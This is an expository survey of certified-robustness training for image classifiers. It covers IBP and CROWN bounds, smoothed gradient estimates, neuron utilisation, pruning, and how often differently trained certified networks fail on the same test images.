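It needs only loss values, so it can detect jumps and works even with bounds that have no usable gradient. But 256 evaluations cover just 128 directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. RGS averages the ordinary gradients at a few perturbed points (two in these experiments). This takes far less compute but misses jumps, because a jump doesn't affect the gradients on either side of it. In the CROWN example, RGS would give an average slope of about $+0.8$, which still has the wrong sign.

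The first experiments used a three-layer network with 5,200 parameters on MNIST and 6,800 on CIFAR-10. All figures are certified accuracy in per cent, this time computed with the complete verifier MN-BaB.

| Setting | IBP, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, ordinary gradient | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 91.23 | 87.02 | 90.04 | 91.53 |
| MNIST 0.3 | 77.23 | 74.00 | 66.69 | 74.28 |
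| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 37.69 | 34.09 | 36.72 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 25.72 | 21.75 | 22.97 | 22.19 |

IBP outperforms CROWN with ordinary gradients in all four settings, and PGPE reverses the ranking in each. Part of the reversal comes from IBP getting worse, probably because PGPE estimates gradients poorly. At CIFAR-10 8/255, CROWN also got worse, so the reversal there comes entirely from IBP's larger decline. Starting the PGPE runs from adversarially trained networks may also have put IBP at a disadvantage, because its interval bounds are very wide on such networks.

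Two other comparisons are more convincing. On an MNIST network with only 1,100 parameters, at a radius of 0.1, PGPE raised CROWN from 68.47 to 85.00 per cent, above the 82.46 that IBP reached with ordinary gradients. On the three-layer MNIST network at the same radius, RGS raised CROWN from 90.04 to 91.88 per cent but slightly lowered IBP, from 91.23 to 90.46. If noise in the weights improved training in general, IBP should have gained as well.

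RGS also made it possible to train five-layer networks. Blank cells are combinations that Balauca and colleagues did not report.

| Setting | Parameters | IBP | MTL-IBP | CROWN | CROWN with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 166,000 | 95.82 | 96.25 | 95.95 | 97.15 |
| MNIST 0.1 | 1.25 million | | 97.17 | | 97.61 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 281,000 | 45.36 | 53.81 | 53.16 | 54.91 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 1.25 million | | 56.36 | | 59.34 |
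| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 1.17 million | 13.92 | 18.07 | | 19.73 |
| MNIST 0.3 | 166,000 | 87.71 | 88.68 | | 87.04 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 281,000 | 29.12 | 29.62 | | 25.25 |

At small radii, CROWN with RGS beats the best IBP-based methods on the same network. But the paradox barely applied at CIFAR-10 2/255, where CROWN was already almost eight points ahead of IBP without smoothing. At large radii, where the paradox is strongest, CROWN still trailed IBP with smoothing. Starting from IBP-trained weights raised it to 88.69 per cent on MNIST and 29.25 per cent on CIFAR-10, about level with the IBP-based methods. Balauca and colleagues suspect that large radii require the strong regularisation that IBP provides.

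These experiments show that difficult optimisation explains a good part of the paradox in small networks at small radii, but they don't show which defect of the loss surface matters most. RGS cannot detect jumps, so its success suggests that it helps by smoothing the other irregularities or through some further effect of the noise. Balauca and colleagues leave open whether other causes contribute to the paradox.

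Compute is the main obstacle to going further. At the reported speeds, PGPE with CROWN took about 840 GPU-hours for the three-layer CIFAR-10 network. RGS took about 350 for the smaller five-layer one, which MTL-IBP trains in just over three hours on a single GPU. RGS only doubles the work per step, and most of the remaining compute goes into the CROWN bounds. The bounds alone make training CNN7 infeasible. In Balauca and colleagues' comparison at CIFAR-10 2/255, MTL-IBP with CNN7 has a certified accuracy about four points higher than the best smoothed network.

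### Traits of IBP or of certifiability?

IBP therefore remains the standard choice. De Palma attributes the success of the loosest relaxations to their relative smoothness and continuity, and Kaulen and colleagues confirm that the best current methods still rely on IBP. Nearly all the deterministic certified networks studied, including all six kinds in CTBench, had interval bounds in their training loss. A trait these networks share could come from IBP and have little to do with certifiability.

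Results from Jovanović and colleagues suggest that this is a real concern. At a radius of 0.3, CROWN certified 70.2 per cent of images on their CROWN-trained convolutional MNIST network, but IBP certified none. On the DeepZ-trained network, DeepZ certified 69.8 per cent and IBP 0.4 per cent. On the IBP-trained network, IBP certified 86.8 per cent and DeepZ only 12.4 per cent. Training with a relaxation evidently shapes the network to suit that relaxation's bounds, so high propagation tightness is very likely a trait of IBP training.

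It is less clear whether certification requires low fragmentation. Jovanović and colleagues attribute the jumps late in CROWN training to a larger share of neurons that stay unstable. This suggests that IBP may suppress unstable neurons more than certification requires. Settling the question would require CROWN networks of CTBench's size trained without interval bounds, which don't yet exist.

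## How many neurons stay active

Interval bounds may also lead to fewer active neurons. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues measure this as utilisation, the share of neurons that an unperturbed input activates. Their abstract lists sparser activations among the general properties of certified networks, but their measurements are more mixed.

### Off, dead, unstable and pruned

Low utilisation is easy to confuse with other kinds of sparsity. For example, suppose a layer has four neurons and one input $x$, which lies between 0 and 1 for every image. One image has $x=0.5$, and the perturbation radius is 0.1.

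| Neuron | Input range in the box | At the image | Within the box | Over all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.2)$ | $[0.2,\,0.4]$ | on | always on | on for some |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.45)$ | $[-0.05,\,0.15]$ | on | unstable | on for some |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.8)$ | $[-0.4,\,-0.2]$ | off | always off | on for some |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ | $[-1.6,\,-1.4]$ | off | always off | dead |

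Two of the four neurons are on for the image, so utilisation is 50 per cent. The last neuron is dead (off for every possible input), whereas the one above it would come on at $x=0.9$. All four weights are 1, so weight sparsity, the share of weights equal to zero, is 0 per cent. A layer can also have most weights at zero and every neuron on.

Utilisation also does not show how much of a network is in use. Suppose a layer has ten neurons, and each is active for only one of ten equally common classes. Utilisation is 10 per cent, although every neuron helps to tell the classes apart. Utilisation would also be 10 per cent if one neuron were always active and the other nine were dead. CTBench does not report the number of dead neurons separately, so its figures cannot distinguish these cases.

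### Why switching neurons off narrows the boxes

How much of an interval's width survives a ReLU depends on where the interval lies:

| State | Input interval | Output interval | Width passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always off | $[-3,-1]$ | $[0,0]$ | 0 |
| Unstable | $[-0.5,1.5]$ | $[0,1.5]$ | 1.5 |
| Always on | $[1,3]$ | $[1,3]$ | 2 |

If the next layer gives these neurons weights of 1, 1 and $-1$, its interval has a width of $0+1.5+2=3.5$, since IBP uses the weights' absolute values. Lowering the third neuron's bias by 4, without changing any weights, moves that neuron's input interval to $[-3,-1]$ and reduces the width of the next layer's interval to 1.5.

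Some of this gain is real, because a perturbation can't pass through a neuron that stays off. But IBP exaggerates it. In the hBox example of subtracting two identical neurons, the result is always 0, but IBP's interval is $[-2,2]$ when both neurons are always on. Lowering their biases until both are always off shrinks the interval to $[0,0]$, even though the function on this box hasn't changed. hBox's interval would stay the same, because it was already exact.

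The need to classify images pushes training to keep some neurons active, because a network with every neuron off gives the same answer for every image. But a neuron that has switched off is hard to reactivate. If its upper bound is below zero for every training image, no gradient flows through it, and only changes in earlier layers can bring it back.

### The imbalance in IBP training

Shi and colleagues observed the resulting imbalance in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*. They counted a neuron as active if its IBP interval lies entirely above zero and as inactive if it lies entirely below. The table shows their results for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with parts of batch normalisation removed. The last row shows their full method. They computed the certified accuracies using IBP alone.

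| Batch normalisation | Active (%) | Inactive (%) | Natural accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.37 | 90.57 | 42.64 | 30.09 |
| Centring only | 13.48 | 84.73 | 44.64 | 31.93 |
| Rescaling only | 16.94 | 80.40 | 45.59 | 32.22 |
| Both | 21.30 | 75.90 | 48.28 | 34.42 |

Centring helps because it moves each neuron's typical input back to zero before a learned shift. Shi and colleagues can only conjecture why rescaling also helps. Accuracy rises with the share of active neurons in every row, but batch normalisation also makes networks easier to train, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of having more active neurons.

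These shares understate utilisation, because an unperturbed image also activates some of the unstable neurons. In the last row, only 2.8 per cent of neurons are unstable, so utilisation there must lie between 21.3 and 24.1 per cent.

Their activation regulariser addresses the imbalance directly. Let $c_j$ be the midpoint of neuron $j$'s input interval and $\bar c$ the average midpoint in the layer. The regulariser compares how much active and inactive neurons contribute to the layer's mean and variance:

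$$\alpha=\frac{\sum_{\text{active}}c_j}{-\sum_{\text{inactive}}c_j},\qquad \beta=\frac{\sum_{\text{active}}(c_j-\bar c)^2}{\sum_{\text{inactive}}(c_j-\bar c)^2}.$$

It adds a penalty whenever either ratio falls below 0.5 or rises above 2. Both ratios are needed because $\alpha$ can be 1 even when most neurons are inactive. For example, a layer with one midpoint at 9 and nine at $-1$ has $\alpha=9/9=1$, but only a tenth of its neurons are active. The layer still incurs a penalty because $\beta=81/9=9$.

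A companion width term penalises any layer whose average interval is more than twice as wide as the input's. Both terms fade to zero as the radius reaches its target. Added to a network with full batch normalisation and the new initialisation, the activation term raised certified accuracy from 32.37 to 33.54 per cent and natural accuracy from 45.41 to 46.71 per cent. The width term alone gave 33.26 per cent certified accuracy, and the two together gave 34.42 per cent. Standard deviations over five runs were at most 0.44 points for certified accuracy. These gains are fairly good evidence that the imbalance was hurting IBP training at this radius.

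The initialisation controls interval width rather than activation. Before training, a layer with $n$ inputs per neuron multiplies the average interval width by $\tfrac n2\,\mathbb E|W|$, with the factor of one half coming from the ReLU. In CNN7's widest layer, where $n=32{,}768$, this multiplier is about 45 for the common Xavier initialisation and about 111 for the Kaiming version that CTBench's adversarially trained networks use. Drawing the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$ makes the multiplier exactly 1. This initialisation did not improve certified accuracy by itself, but it added about 0.8 points when combined with the regularisers.

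With all the changes, the best run certified 34.97 per cent of images after 160 passes over the data. An earlier version of CROWN-IBP took 2,000 passes to reach 33.38 per cent.

CROWN-IBP is a useful test of the interval argument because its linear bounds are exact for neurons that are always on or always off. As expected, it had less of an imbalance. In one setting, about 19 per cent of its neurons were active without the regulariser, more than in Shi and colleagues' improved IBP network. Adding the initialisation and regularisers to CROWN-IBP did not significantly change its accuracy.

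The version they used switches to pure IBP bounds by the end of the warm-up. If its neurons still stay active, the warm-up must have a lasting effect on which neurons remain active. IBP networks with shorter warm-ups also ended up with more inactive neurons.

### Utilisation in CTBench

Standard training gives a utilisation of 42.99 per cent on MNIST and 35.79 per cent on CIFAR-10. More than half the neurons are therefore inactive for a typical image even without a robustness objective, so inactivity alone doesn't indicate damage.

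Mao and colleagues were surprised that, on MNIST at 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP and were also more accurate. The advantage in natural accuracy is reliable. Over three seeds, IBP averaged 98.86 per cent, TAPS 99.20 and MTL-IBP 99.16, with standard deviations of at most 0.06. TAPS also had clearly higher certified accuracy than IBP (98.50 against 98.25 per cent), but MTL-IBP's 98.31 is only about one standard deviation above IBP's.

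This result fits poorly with the interval argument, at least as an explanation of how methods rank. MTL-IBP gives the IBP loss a weight of only 0.02 in this setting. If IBP's tendency to make neurons inactive were the main influence, MTL-IBP should have kept more neurons active than pure IBP.

The pattern changed at the larger radius of 0.3, where TAPS and MTL-IBP kept more neurons active than IBP, whose utilisation did not rise. EDAC, an adversarial training method, behaved much like TAPS and MTL-IBP. Mao and colleagues suggest that the ability to keep as many neurons active as the task requires could be crucial for both kinds of robustness.

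The accuracies give this idea only modest support. At radius 0.3, average natural accuracy was 98.55 per cent for IBP, 98.58 for TAPS and 98.75 for MTL-IBP, so only MTL-IBP had a clear lead. Certified accuracy hardly differed between the certified methods at this radius. EDAC had higher adversarial accuracy than PGD at 0.3 (95.02 against 93.83 per cent), but the two were level at 0.1.

On CIFAR-10, no certified method activated more neurons at the larger radius. The adversarial methods followed the same pattern as on MNIST. Mao and colleagues conclude that certified training has not solved the problem of neuron utilisation, especially at large radii.

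They are more cautious in their appendix than in their abstract, reporting that utilisation follows no consistent pattern across datasets and that certified training sometimes produces higher utilisation than adversarial training. This can be consistent with the abstract if the abstract compares certified networks with standard ones. The 21 to 24 per cent for the IBP network of Shi and colleagues is well below the 35.79 per cent for standard training on CIFAR-10, though the two networks come from different experiments.

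### What the training differences can explain

The L1 penalty is unlikely to have caused these patterns. At MNIST 0.1, its weight was $2\times10^{-6}$ for IBP, half that for TAPS and five times that for MTL-IBP, yet TAPS and MTL-IBP both switched off more neurons than IBP. At 0.3, IBP and MTL-IBP had the same penalty but different utilisation. At CIFAR-10 8/255, no certified method had any L1 penalty, so it can't explain why they failed to keep neurons on. Batch normalisation also cancels any uniform shrinking of a layer's weights, because it rescales the layer's output before the ReLU.

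Initialisation can't explain differences among the certified methods either, since they all share it. Adversarial training uses a different initialisation, which could affect the comparison, but probably not directly. Both initialisations draw weights symmetrically around zero, so about half the neurons are active before training.

The warm-up regulariser's activation term pushes towards a balance of active and inactive neurons, so it should make certified networks less sparse than they would otherwise be. It therefore explains low utilisation poorly, but it could plausibly explain the cases where certified networks have higher utilisation than adversarially trained ones, which had no such term. The regulariser's width term may partly offset this effect, because switching neurons off is one way to narrow the boxes.

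The surprising result at MNIST 0.1 may also reflect a difference in training loss. At that radius, TAPS and MTL-IBP were trained with 30 per cent of the loss weight on unperturbed images, and IBP with none. At 0.3, all three were trained with none. The ranking of the three methods changes between the two radii, but so does the training loss, and CTBench has no run that separates the effect of the loss from that of the radius.

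The evidence does not consistently show that sparse activation is either the source of robustness or a harmful side effect of it. TAPS and MTL-IBP had higher natural accuracy at MNIST 0.1, which would not be expected if inactive neurons simply reduced capacity. But the activation regulariser improved IBP networks in which at least three quarters of the neurons were inactive, so a network can probably have too few active neurons. Even in those networks, the sign constraints that Mao and colleagues described in 2023 are another possible explanation for lost capacity.

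Pushing harder to keep neurons active isn't always better. Kaulen and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP achieved a better trade-off between natural and certified accuracy on TinyImageNet when they gave the warm-up regulariser a lower weight than earlier work had. However, they tuned this weight jointly with the L1 penalty and the warm-up length, and lowering it also relaxes the width term, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of neuron activation.

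### Pruning certified networks

Pruning tests sparsity more directly because it deliberately removes parts of a network. But it mostly removes weights, which can change the number of active neurons in an unexpected direction.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, argue that pruning should tighten IBP bounds, because a linear layer multiplies interval widths by $|W|$ and zeros in $W$ make the result smaller. This is true for a single linear layer but not necessarily after a ReLU, so whether pruning helps has to be tested experimentally. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 and the radius is 0.1, the input to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-2x_2)$ lies in $[-1.3,-0.7]$, so the neuron is inactive and its output interval has zero width. Pruning the weight of $-2$ leaves $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, which is active and has an output interval of width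 0.2.

Their main method is iterative magnitude pruning. It trains a network, removes the fifth of the weights closest to zero, resets the remaining weights to their initial values and trains again. After 16 rounds, about 3 per cent of the weights are left. The network has seven layers but is smaller than CNN7, and Li and colleagues tested it on 200 images with a complete verifier and a limit of 300 seconds per image. Certified training here means CROWN-IBP, averaged over five seeds. Adversarial training uses a one-step attack with a penalty on non-linearity, in a single run. These are the CIFAR-10 results at 2/255:

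| Training | What they removed | Share left (%) | Natural accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | nothing | 100 | 54.1 | 43.0 |
| Certified | small weights | 13 | 61.0 | 50.1 |
| Certified | small weights, with stability penalty | 21 | 62.2 | 51.2 |
| Certified | whole channels | 79 | 59.2 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial | nothing | 100 | 82.4 | 1.5 |
| Adversarial | small weights | 3 | 62.2 | 23.5 |
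| Adversarial | whole channels | 35 | 56.9 | 26.0 |

With certified training, pruning improved both standard and certified accuracy, the latter by up to 8.2 points. The abstract attributes this gain to standard training, but the experiment used certified training. Removing small weights also raised certified accuracy by 4.7 points on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and by 5.3 points on SVHN.

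Li and colleagues found that the share of unstable neurons generally fell as they pruned further. With adversarial training, however, adversarial accuracy fell from 68.6 to 55.4 per cent when only 3 per cent of the weights remained. As with Xiao and colleagues' penalty on unstable neurons, robustness became easier to prove but probably held for fewer inputs.

The certified gains are harder to interpret. The same 200 images were used to choose the best pruned network and to report its results, which inflates the figures somewhat. However, pruned networks beat the full one at almost every level of sparsity. At 8/255, removing small weights raised certified accuracy by only 0.5 points, equivalent to one image in 200.

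The unpruned baseline was also weak. It certified 43.0 per cent of test images at 2/255, compared with 51.3 per cent for a four-layer IBP network in the 2023 experiments by Mao and colleagues. Pruning may partly have made up for poor training. CTBench's test of the L1 penalty on well-tuned IBP networks is consistent with this. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best penalty raised certified accuracy by about half a point compared with no penalty, and a stronger one lowered it by 1.3 points. At 8/255, even the smallest penalty lowered it by 0.9 points. An L1 penalty is milder than pruning, but gains of seven or eight points seem unlikely for a network that is already well trained.

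Resetting and retraining the remaining weights seems to matter more than removing the others. When Li and colleagues kept the trained weights after each round of pruning instead of resetting them, results were always worse and tended to collapse by the third round. In an SVHN experiment with a single round of pruning, certified accuracy was 48.99 per cent before pruning, 49.48 per cent with 10 per cent of the weights left, and 45.56 per cent with 5 per cent left.

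The stability penalty adds something on cause. It adapts Xiao and colleagues' penalty by dividing the product of a neuron's bounds by $\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the scale that batch normalisation learns for its channel:

$$-\tanh\!\left(1+\frac{l\,u}{\gamma^2}\right).$$

For an interval of $[-1,1]$, the adapted penalty is 0 when $\gamma=1$ and about 1 when $\gamma=0.5$, so it mainly penalises channels with a small scale, which tend to matter less. The original penalty made neurons more stable than the adapted one did, but certified accuracy at 2/255 was 46.3 per cent with the original penalty, 51.2 with the adapted one and 50.1 with pruning alone. It therefore seems to matter which neurons the penalty affects.

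None of these experiments measured utilisation. Removing whole channels comes closest, since it makes their neurons permanently unavailable. The network with 21 per cent fewer channels had higher natural and certified accuracy than the full one, so those channels were evidently not needed. However, this method also penalises the size of every $\gamma$ during training, so the higher accuracy may come from that penalty.

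*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), a reinforcement learning paper, proves that removing weights from a fixed control policy never reduces its certified robustness. The proof uses a global Lipschitz bound, which doesn't depend on which neurons are active, so it avoids the problem in the example above. But the guarantee doesn't cover task performance, and a policy with no weights left would be perfectly robust but useless. Further training can also enlarge the remaining weights and undo the gain. Robustness improved on a simulated hopping robot until about 40 per cent of the weights were gone, after which the loss of task performance dominated. On a walking robot, it rose at first and collapsed beyond 50 per cent.

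### Sparsity and verification speed

In CTBench, networks with sparser activations were not necessarily faster to certify. At MNIST 0.1, certifying the IBP network took about 42 minutes, compared with 100 for TAPS and 113 for MTL-IBP, although both had fewer active neurons. A verifier splits only on unstable neurons, so a neuron that is always on causes no more splits than one that is always off.

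Pruning sped up verification of the adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Li and colleagues report that the average time per image fell from 279 seconds to 135 after removing small weights and to 73 after removing whole channels. Channel pruning also makes the layers physically smaller. Every three rounds of it removed roughly another 30 per cent of the channels. With the faster, incomplete CROWN verifier, this cut the time by 60 to 80 per cent for adversarially trained networks and by about half for certified ones.

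Their complete-verification times for certified networks are less trustworthy. Six of the ten are identical for SVHN and CIFAR-10 to a hundredth of a second, which suggests a copying error. If the times are correct, pruning small weights barely speeds up verification on CIFAR-10, from 6.68 to 6.65 seconds per image.

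## Whether different networks fail on the same inputs

Certified networks differ considerably in tightness, in their share of unstable neurons and in how many neurons stay active, but they tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues report this pattern across training algorithms, verifiers and architectures, and suggest that each input may have an intrinsic difficulty. The size of the overlap is well established, but it is much less clear that certified networks share more failures than ordinary networks do.

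### Three kinds of failure

Here, a network passes an image if it classifies the image correctly and the verifier proves the prediction robust. It can fail in three ways. It may misclassify the unperturbed image. It may classify that image correctly but change its answer under an attack. Or the attack may not change the answer, but the verifier finds no proof of robustness in the time allowed, which leaves the image undecided.

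Each cell shows the percentages of test images that are misclassified, broken and undecided, in that order. These percentages come from the gaps between natural, adversarial and certified accuracy in CTBench.

| Training method | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 | TinyImageNet 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1.5 / 4.2 / 0.5 | 32.5 / 11.4 / 0.1 | 51.5 / 13.0 / 0.2 | 73.2 / 6.9 / 0.0 |
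| CROWN-IBP | 1.5 / 4.2 / 0.4 | 32.4 / 10.3 / 0.2 | 51.8 / 15.5 / 0.2 | 71.6 / 6.1 / 0.2 |
| SABR | 1.3 / 4.2 / 0.8 | 22.1 / 12.3 / 2.0 | 47.3 / 16.6 / 0.8 | 69.4 / 9.4 / 0.2 |
| TAPS | 1.4 / 3.9 / 0.7 | 25.6 / 11.8 / 1.4 | 50.0 / 14.3 / 0.4 | 71.4 / 6.9 / 0.1 |
| STAPS | 1.3 / 4.4 / 0.7 | 23.0 / 11.0 / 1.9 | 48.5 / 16.0 / 0.4 | 69.4 / 8.1 / 0.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.3 / 4.2 / 0.7 | 21.2 / 11.1 / 3.3 | 45.7 / 18.3 / 0.6 | 64.0 / 7.5 / 0.8 |
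| PGD | 0.6 / 5.6 / 93.8 | 11.3 / 16.3 / 72.4 | 21.3 / 42.8 / 35.9 | 53.2 / 13.6 / 33.2 |

The undecided figures for PGD assume, as Mao and colleagues do, that its certified accuracy is zero.

For certified networks, the verifier leaves at most 3.3 per cent of images undecided, so a better verifier could certify very few more. On the two colour datasets, most failures are misclassifications. They make up about 60 per cent of failures for MTL-IBP at 2/255 and 80 per cent for IBP at 8/255. On MNIST at 0.3, successful attacks account for about two thirds of failures. A count of shared failures therefore mostly reflects misclassifications on CIFAR-10 and successful attacks on MNIST.

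### Counting shared failures

For each setting, Mao and colleagues counted how many of the six certified CNN7 networks pass each of the 10,000 test images. They compared the counts with what six networks of the same certified accuracy would produce if they failed independently. At MNIST 0.3 the average network passes 93.8 per cent of images, so all six would pass $0.938^6$, or about 68 per cent. All six would fail on $0.062^6$ of images, far fewer than one in 10,000.

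| Setting | | 0 pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | All 6 pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | observed | 93 | 25 | 21 | 30 | 32 | 56 | 9,743 |
| | expected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 37 | 900 | 9,062 |
| MNIST 0.3 | observed | 452 | 73 | 53 | 51 | 80 | 111 | 9,180 |
| | expected | 0 | 0 | 2 | 39 | 445 | 2,698 | 6,816 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | observed | 2,350 | 653 | 520 | 564 | 708 | 894 | 4,311 |
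| | expected | 35 | 330 | 1,296 | 2,704 | 3,163 | 1,965 | 507 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | observed | 5,206 | 679 | 487 | 388 | 387 | 585 | 2,268 |
| | expected | 766 | 2,457 | 3,283 | 2,339 | 937 | 200 | 18 |

In every setting, all or none of the networks fail on far more images than would be expected if failures were independent, and only some fail on far fewer. At MNIST 0.3, exactly one network fails on 111 images, compared with the 2,698 expected under independence.

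The number of unperturbed images a network misclassifies limits how many of the shared failures can be ordinary mistakes. On MNIST at 0.3, the STAPS and MTL-IBP networks each misclassify only 126 unperturbed images. All six networks fail on 452 images, and at least one of these two could have passed at least 326 of them had it been more robust. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the MTL-IBP network misclassifies 2,118 unperturbed images, so nearly all of the 2,350 shared failures could be ordinary mistakes.

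Mao and colleagues ran every experiment with the same random seed, and the six methods share an architecture and an initialisation scheme. The networks therefore probably started from identical weights, which may inflate the overlap in their errors.

### Measuring the overlap

The ratio of observed to expected shared failures is a poor measure of overlap because it depends heavily on how rare failures are. On CIFAR-10 the ratio is 67 at 2/255 and 7 at 8/255, and on MNIST at 0.3 it is close to a million.

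Cohen's kappa avoids most of this problem. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used it to compare the errors of neural networks and people image by image, and called the result error consistency. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of images that two networks get right, and $c_{\text{obs}}$ the share on which they agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. Chance alone would give an agreement of

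$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2),$$

and kappa is the part of the remaining distance to full agreement that the two networks cover:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

It is 0 for independent failures and 1 for identical ones.

CTBench compares CNN7 with the smaller CNN5 on MNIST at perturbation radius 0.3. Under IBP training, CNN5 fails on 771 images and CNN7 on 620, and both fail on 526. If their failures were independent, they would share $10{,}000\times0.0771\times0.0620\approx48$. The shared images make up 85 per cent of CNN7's failures and 68 per cent of CNN5's.

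1. The two networks fail on $771+620-526=865$ different images between them, so both pass 9,135.
2. They agree on $526+9{,}135=9{,}661$ images, so $c_{\text{obs}}=0.966$.
3. Chance agreement is $0.9229\times0.9380+0.0771\times0.0620\approx0.870$.
4. Kappa is $(0.966-0.870)/(1-0.870)\approx0.74$.

Kappa could not have reached 1 here, because CNN5 fails on more images than CNN7. Even if CNN5 failed on every image that CNN7 fails on, kappa would be 0.88. The other two training methods give almost the same result.

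| Training method | CNN5 failures | CNN7 failures | Shared | Expected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 771 | 620 | 526 | 48 | 0.74 |
| SABR | 793 | 632 | 541 | 50 | 0.74 |
| MTL-IBP | 746 | 610 | 516 | 46 | 0.74 |

The three CNN5 networks also share 593 failures with each other, where independence predicts 5.

The counts for six networks also give an average kappa. If $k$ of the six networks pass an image, $k(6-k)$ of the 15 possible pairs disagree on it. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the average pair disagrees on 15.1 per cent of images, compared with 47.6 per cent if failures were independent, so kappa is about $1-15.1/47.6=0.68$. The same calculation gives 0.75 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 0.77 for MNIST at 0.1 and 0.86 for MNIST at 0.3. On this measure, the CIFAR-10 networks overlap more at 8/255 than at 2/255, the reverse of what the ratios suggest.

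At MNIST 0.3, changing the training method (0.86) seems to have less effect on which inputs fail than changing the architecture (0.74), though CNN5's lower accuracy explains part of that difference.

### Why independence is a weak baseline

Any two competent classifiers have some hard images in common, such as a blurred digit that could be a four or a nine. Failures that overlap more than expected by chance are therefore weak evidence about the effects of certified training.

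Another comparison in CTBench shows that the baseline is easy to beat. Mao and colleagues applied the same test on CIFAR-10 to two verifiers, MN-BaB and OVAL, which almost always agree.

| Radius | | Neither certifies | One certifies | Both certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | observed | 3,549 | 15 | 6,436 |
| | expected | 1,264 | 4,585 | 4,151 |
| 8/255 | observed | 6,454 | 9 | 3,537 |
| | expected | 4,171 | 4,575 | 1,254 |

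Here the same network is tested twice, and kappa is above 0.99, but joint failures at 2/255 are less than three times the expected number. For six separately trained networks, joint failures are 67 times the expected number, so by that ratio they would look more alike than two tests of one network.

Standard networks also agree much more often than they would if their errors were independent. Mania, Miller and colleagues compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of images, compared with the 62 per cent expected under independence. All 66 misclassified the same 4.7 per cent of images. Independent classifiers with the same average accuracy, about 76 per cent, would almost never all fail on the same image.

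These figures correspond to a kappa of about 0.6. For 20 CIFAR-10 networks from an automated architecture search, Mania and colleagues report an average accuracy of 96.8 per cent and an average agreement of 97.5 per cent, which also gives a kappa of about 0.6. Geirhos and colleagues found values of up to 0.79 between standard networks, the highest on line drawings. In *Trivial or impossible* (2021), Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network, changing one thing at a time, such as the architecture, optimiser, data order or random initialisation. Kappa was around 0.7 whatever they changed. Even a rerun that differed only in hardware randomness agreed with the original no better than a network with a different architecture did, so CTBench's shared seed has probably not added much to the overlap.

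The certified networks' kappa values of 0.68 to 0.86 are in the same range as those of standard networks, or slightly above it. The comparison is rough because the standard figures count only misclassified images, while the certified ones also count broken and undecided images. The datasets and accuracies differ too, and kappa depends partly on accuracy.

Meding and colleagues attribute the agreement among standard networks to the make-up of the datasets. They compared 11 very different ImageNet models, one of them adversarially trained. They found that 46.0 per cent of images were "trivial", with at least 10 models getting them right, and 11.5 per cent were "impossible", with at least 10 getting them wrong. When they removed both groups, kappa fell sharply, in many cases close to zero.

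The certified networks behave in much the same way. Excluding the images on which all six agree from the CTBench counts lowers the average kappa to about 0.1 in all four settings. Some of this drop is inevitable, because the excluded images are all cases of agreement. Still, the overlap among certified networks comes almost entirely from images that all six pass or all six fail.

### Are these the images that standard networks find hard?

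No published study appears to have directly compared the errors of certified and standard networks. CTBench does not make this comparison, nor does it measure how much the errors of several standard networks overlap. But the accuracies it reports set limits on the possible overlap between certified and standard networks' errors.

The standard CNN7 network correctly classifies most of the images on which every certified network fails, provided the images are unperturbed. It misclassifies 873 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At 2/255, all six certified networks fail on the same 2,350 images, so the standard network must classify at least 1,477 of these correctly. The corresponding figures are at least 4,333 of 5,206 at 8/255, and at least 402 of 452 on MNIST at 0.3.

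Much of this follows from the certified networks' lower accuracy. On unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, kappa between the standard network and the MTL-IBP network could not exceed 0.53 at 2/255 or 0.20 at 8/255, even if the MTL-IBP network repeated all of the standard network's mistakes. A fairer test would pair a certified network with a standard network of similar accuracy, such as a smaller one. It would also compare certified networks with the PGD network at 2/255, whose natural accuracy is within three points of the standard network's. These comparisons would take little computation, because Mao and colleagues have released their trained networks and comparing mistakes on unperturbed images needs no verifier.

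Studies of adversarial training provide some indirect evidence. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) examined which changes to an image leave a network's internal representation the same. On CIFAR-10, networks with similar architectures shared many of these invariances when they had the same kind of training, but fewer when only one was adversarially trained. Adversarially trained networks shared many even across different architectures. This makes it plausible that robust networks fail in similar ways to each other and differently from standard ones, but the study compared representations, not mistakes.

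Networks with similar representations can still make different predictions. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) compared networks adversarially trained at the same radius. On ImageNet, networks trained at larger radii had more similar representations but chose the same class for fewer unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, the representations did not consistently become more similar as the radius increased.

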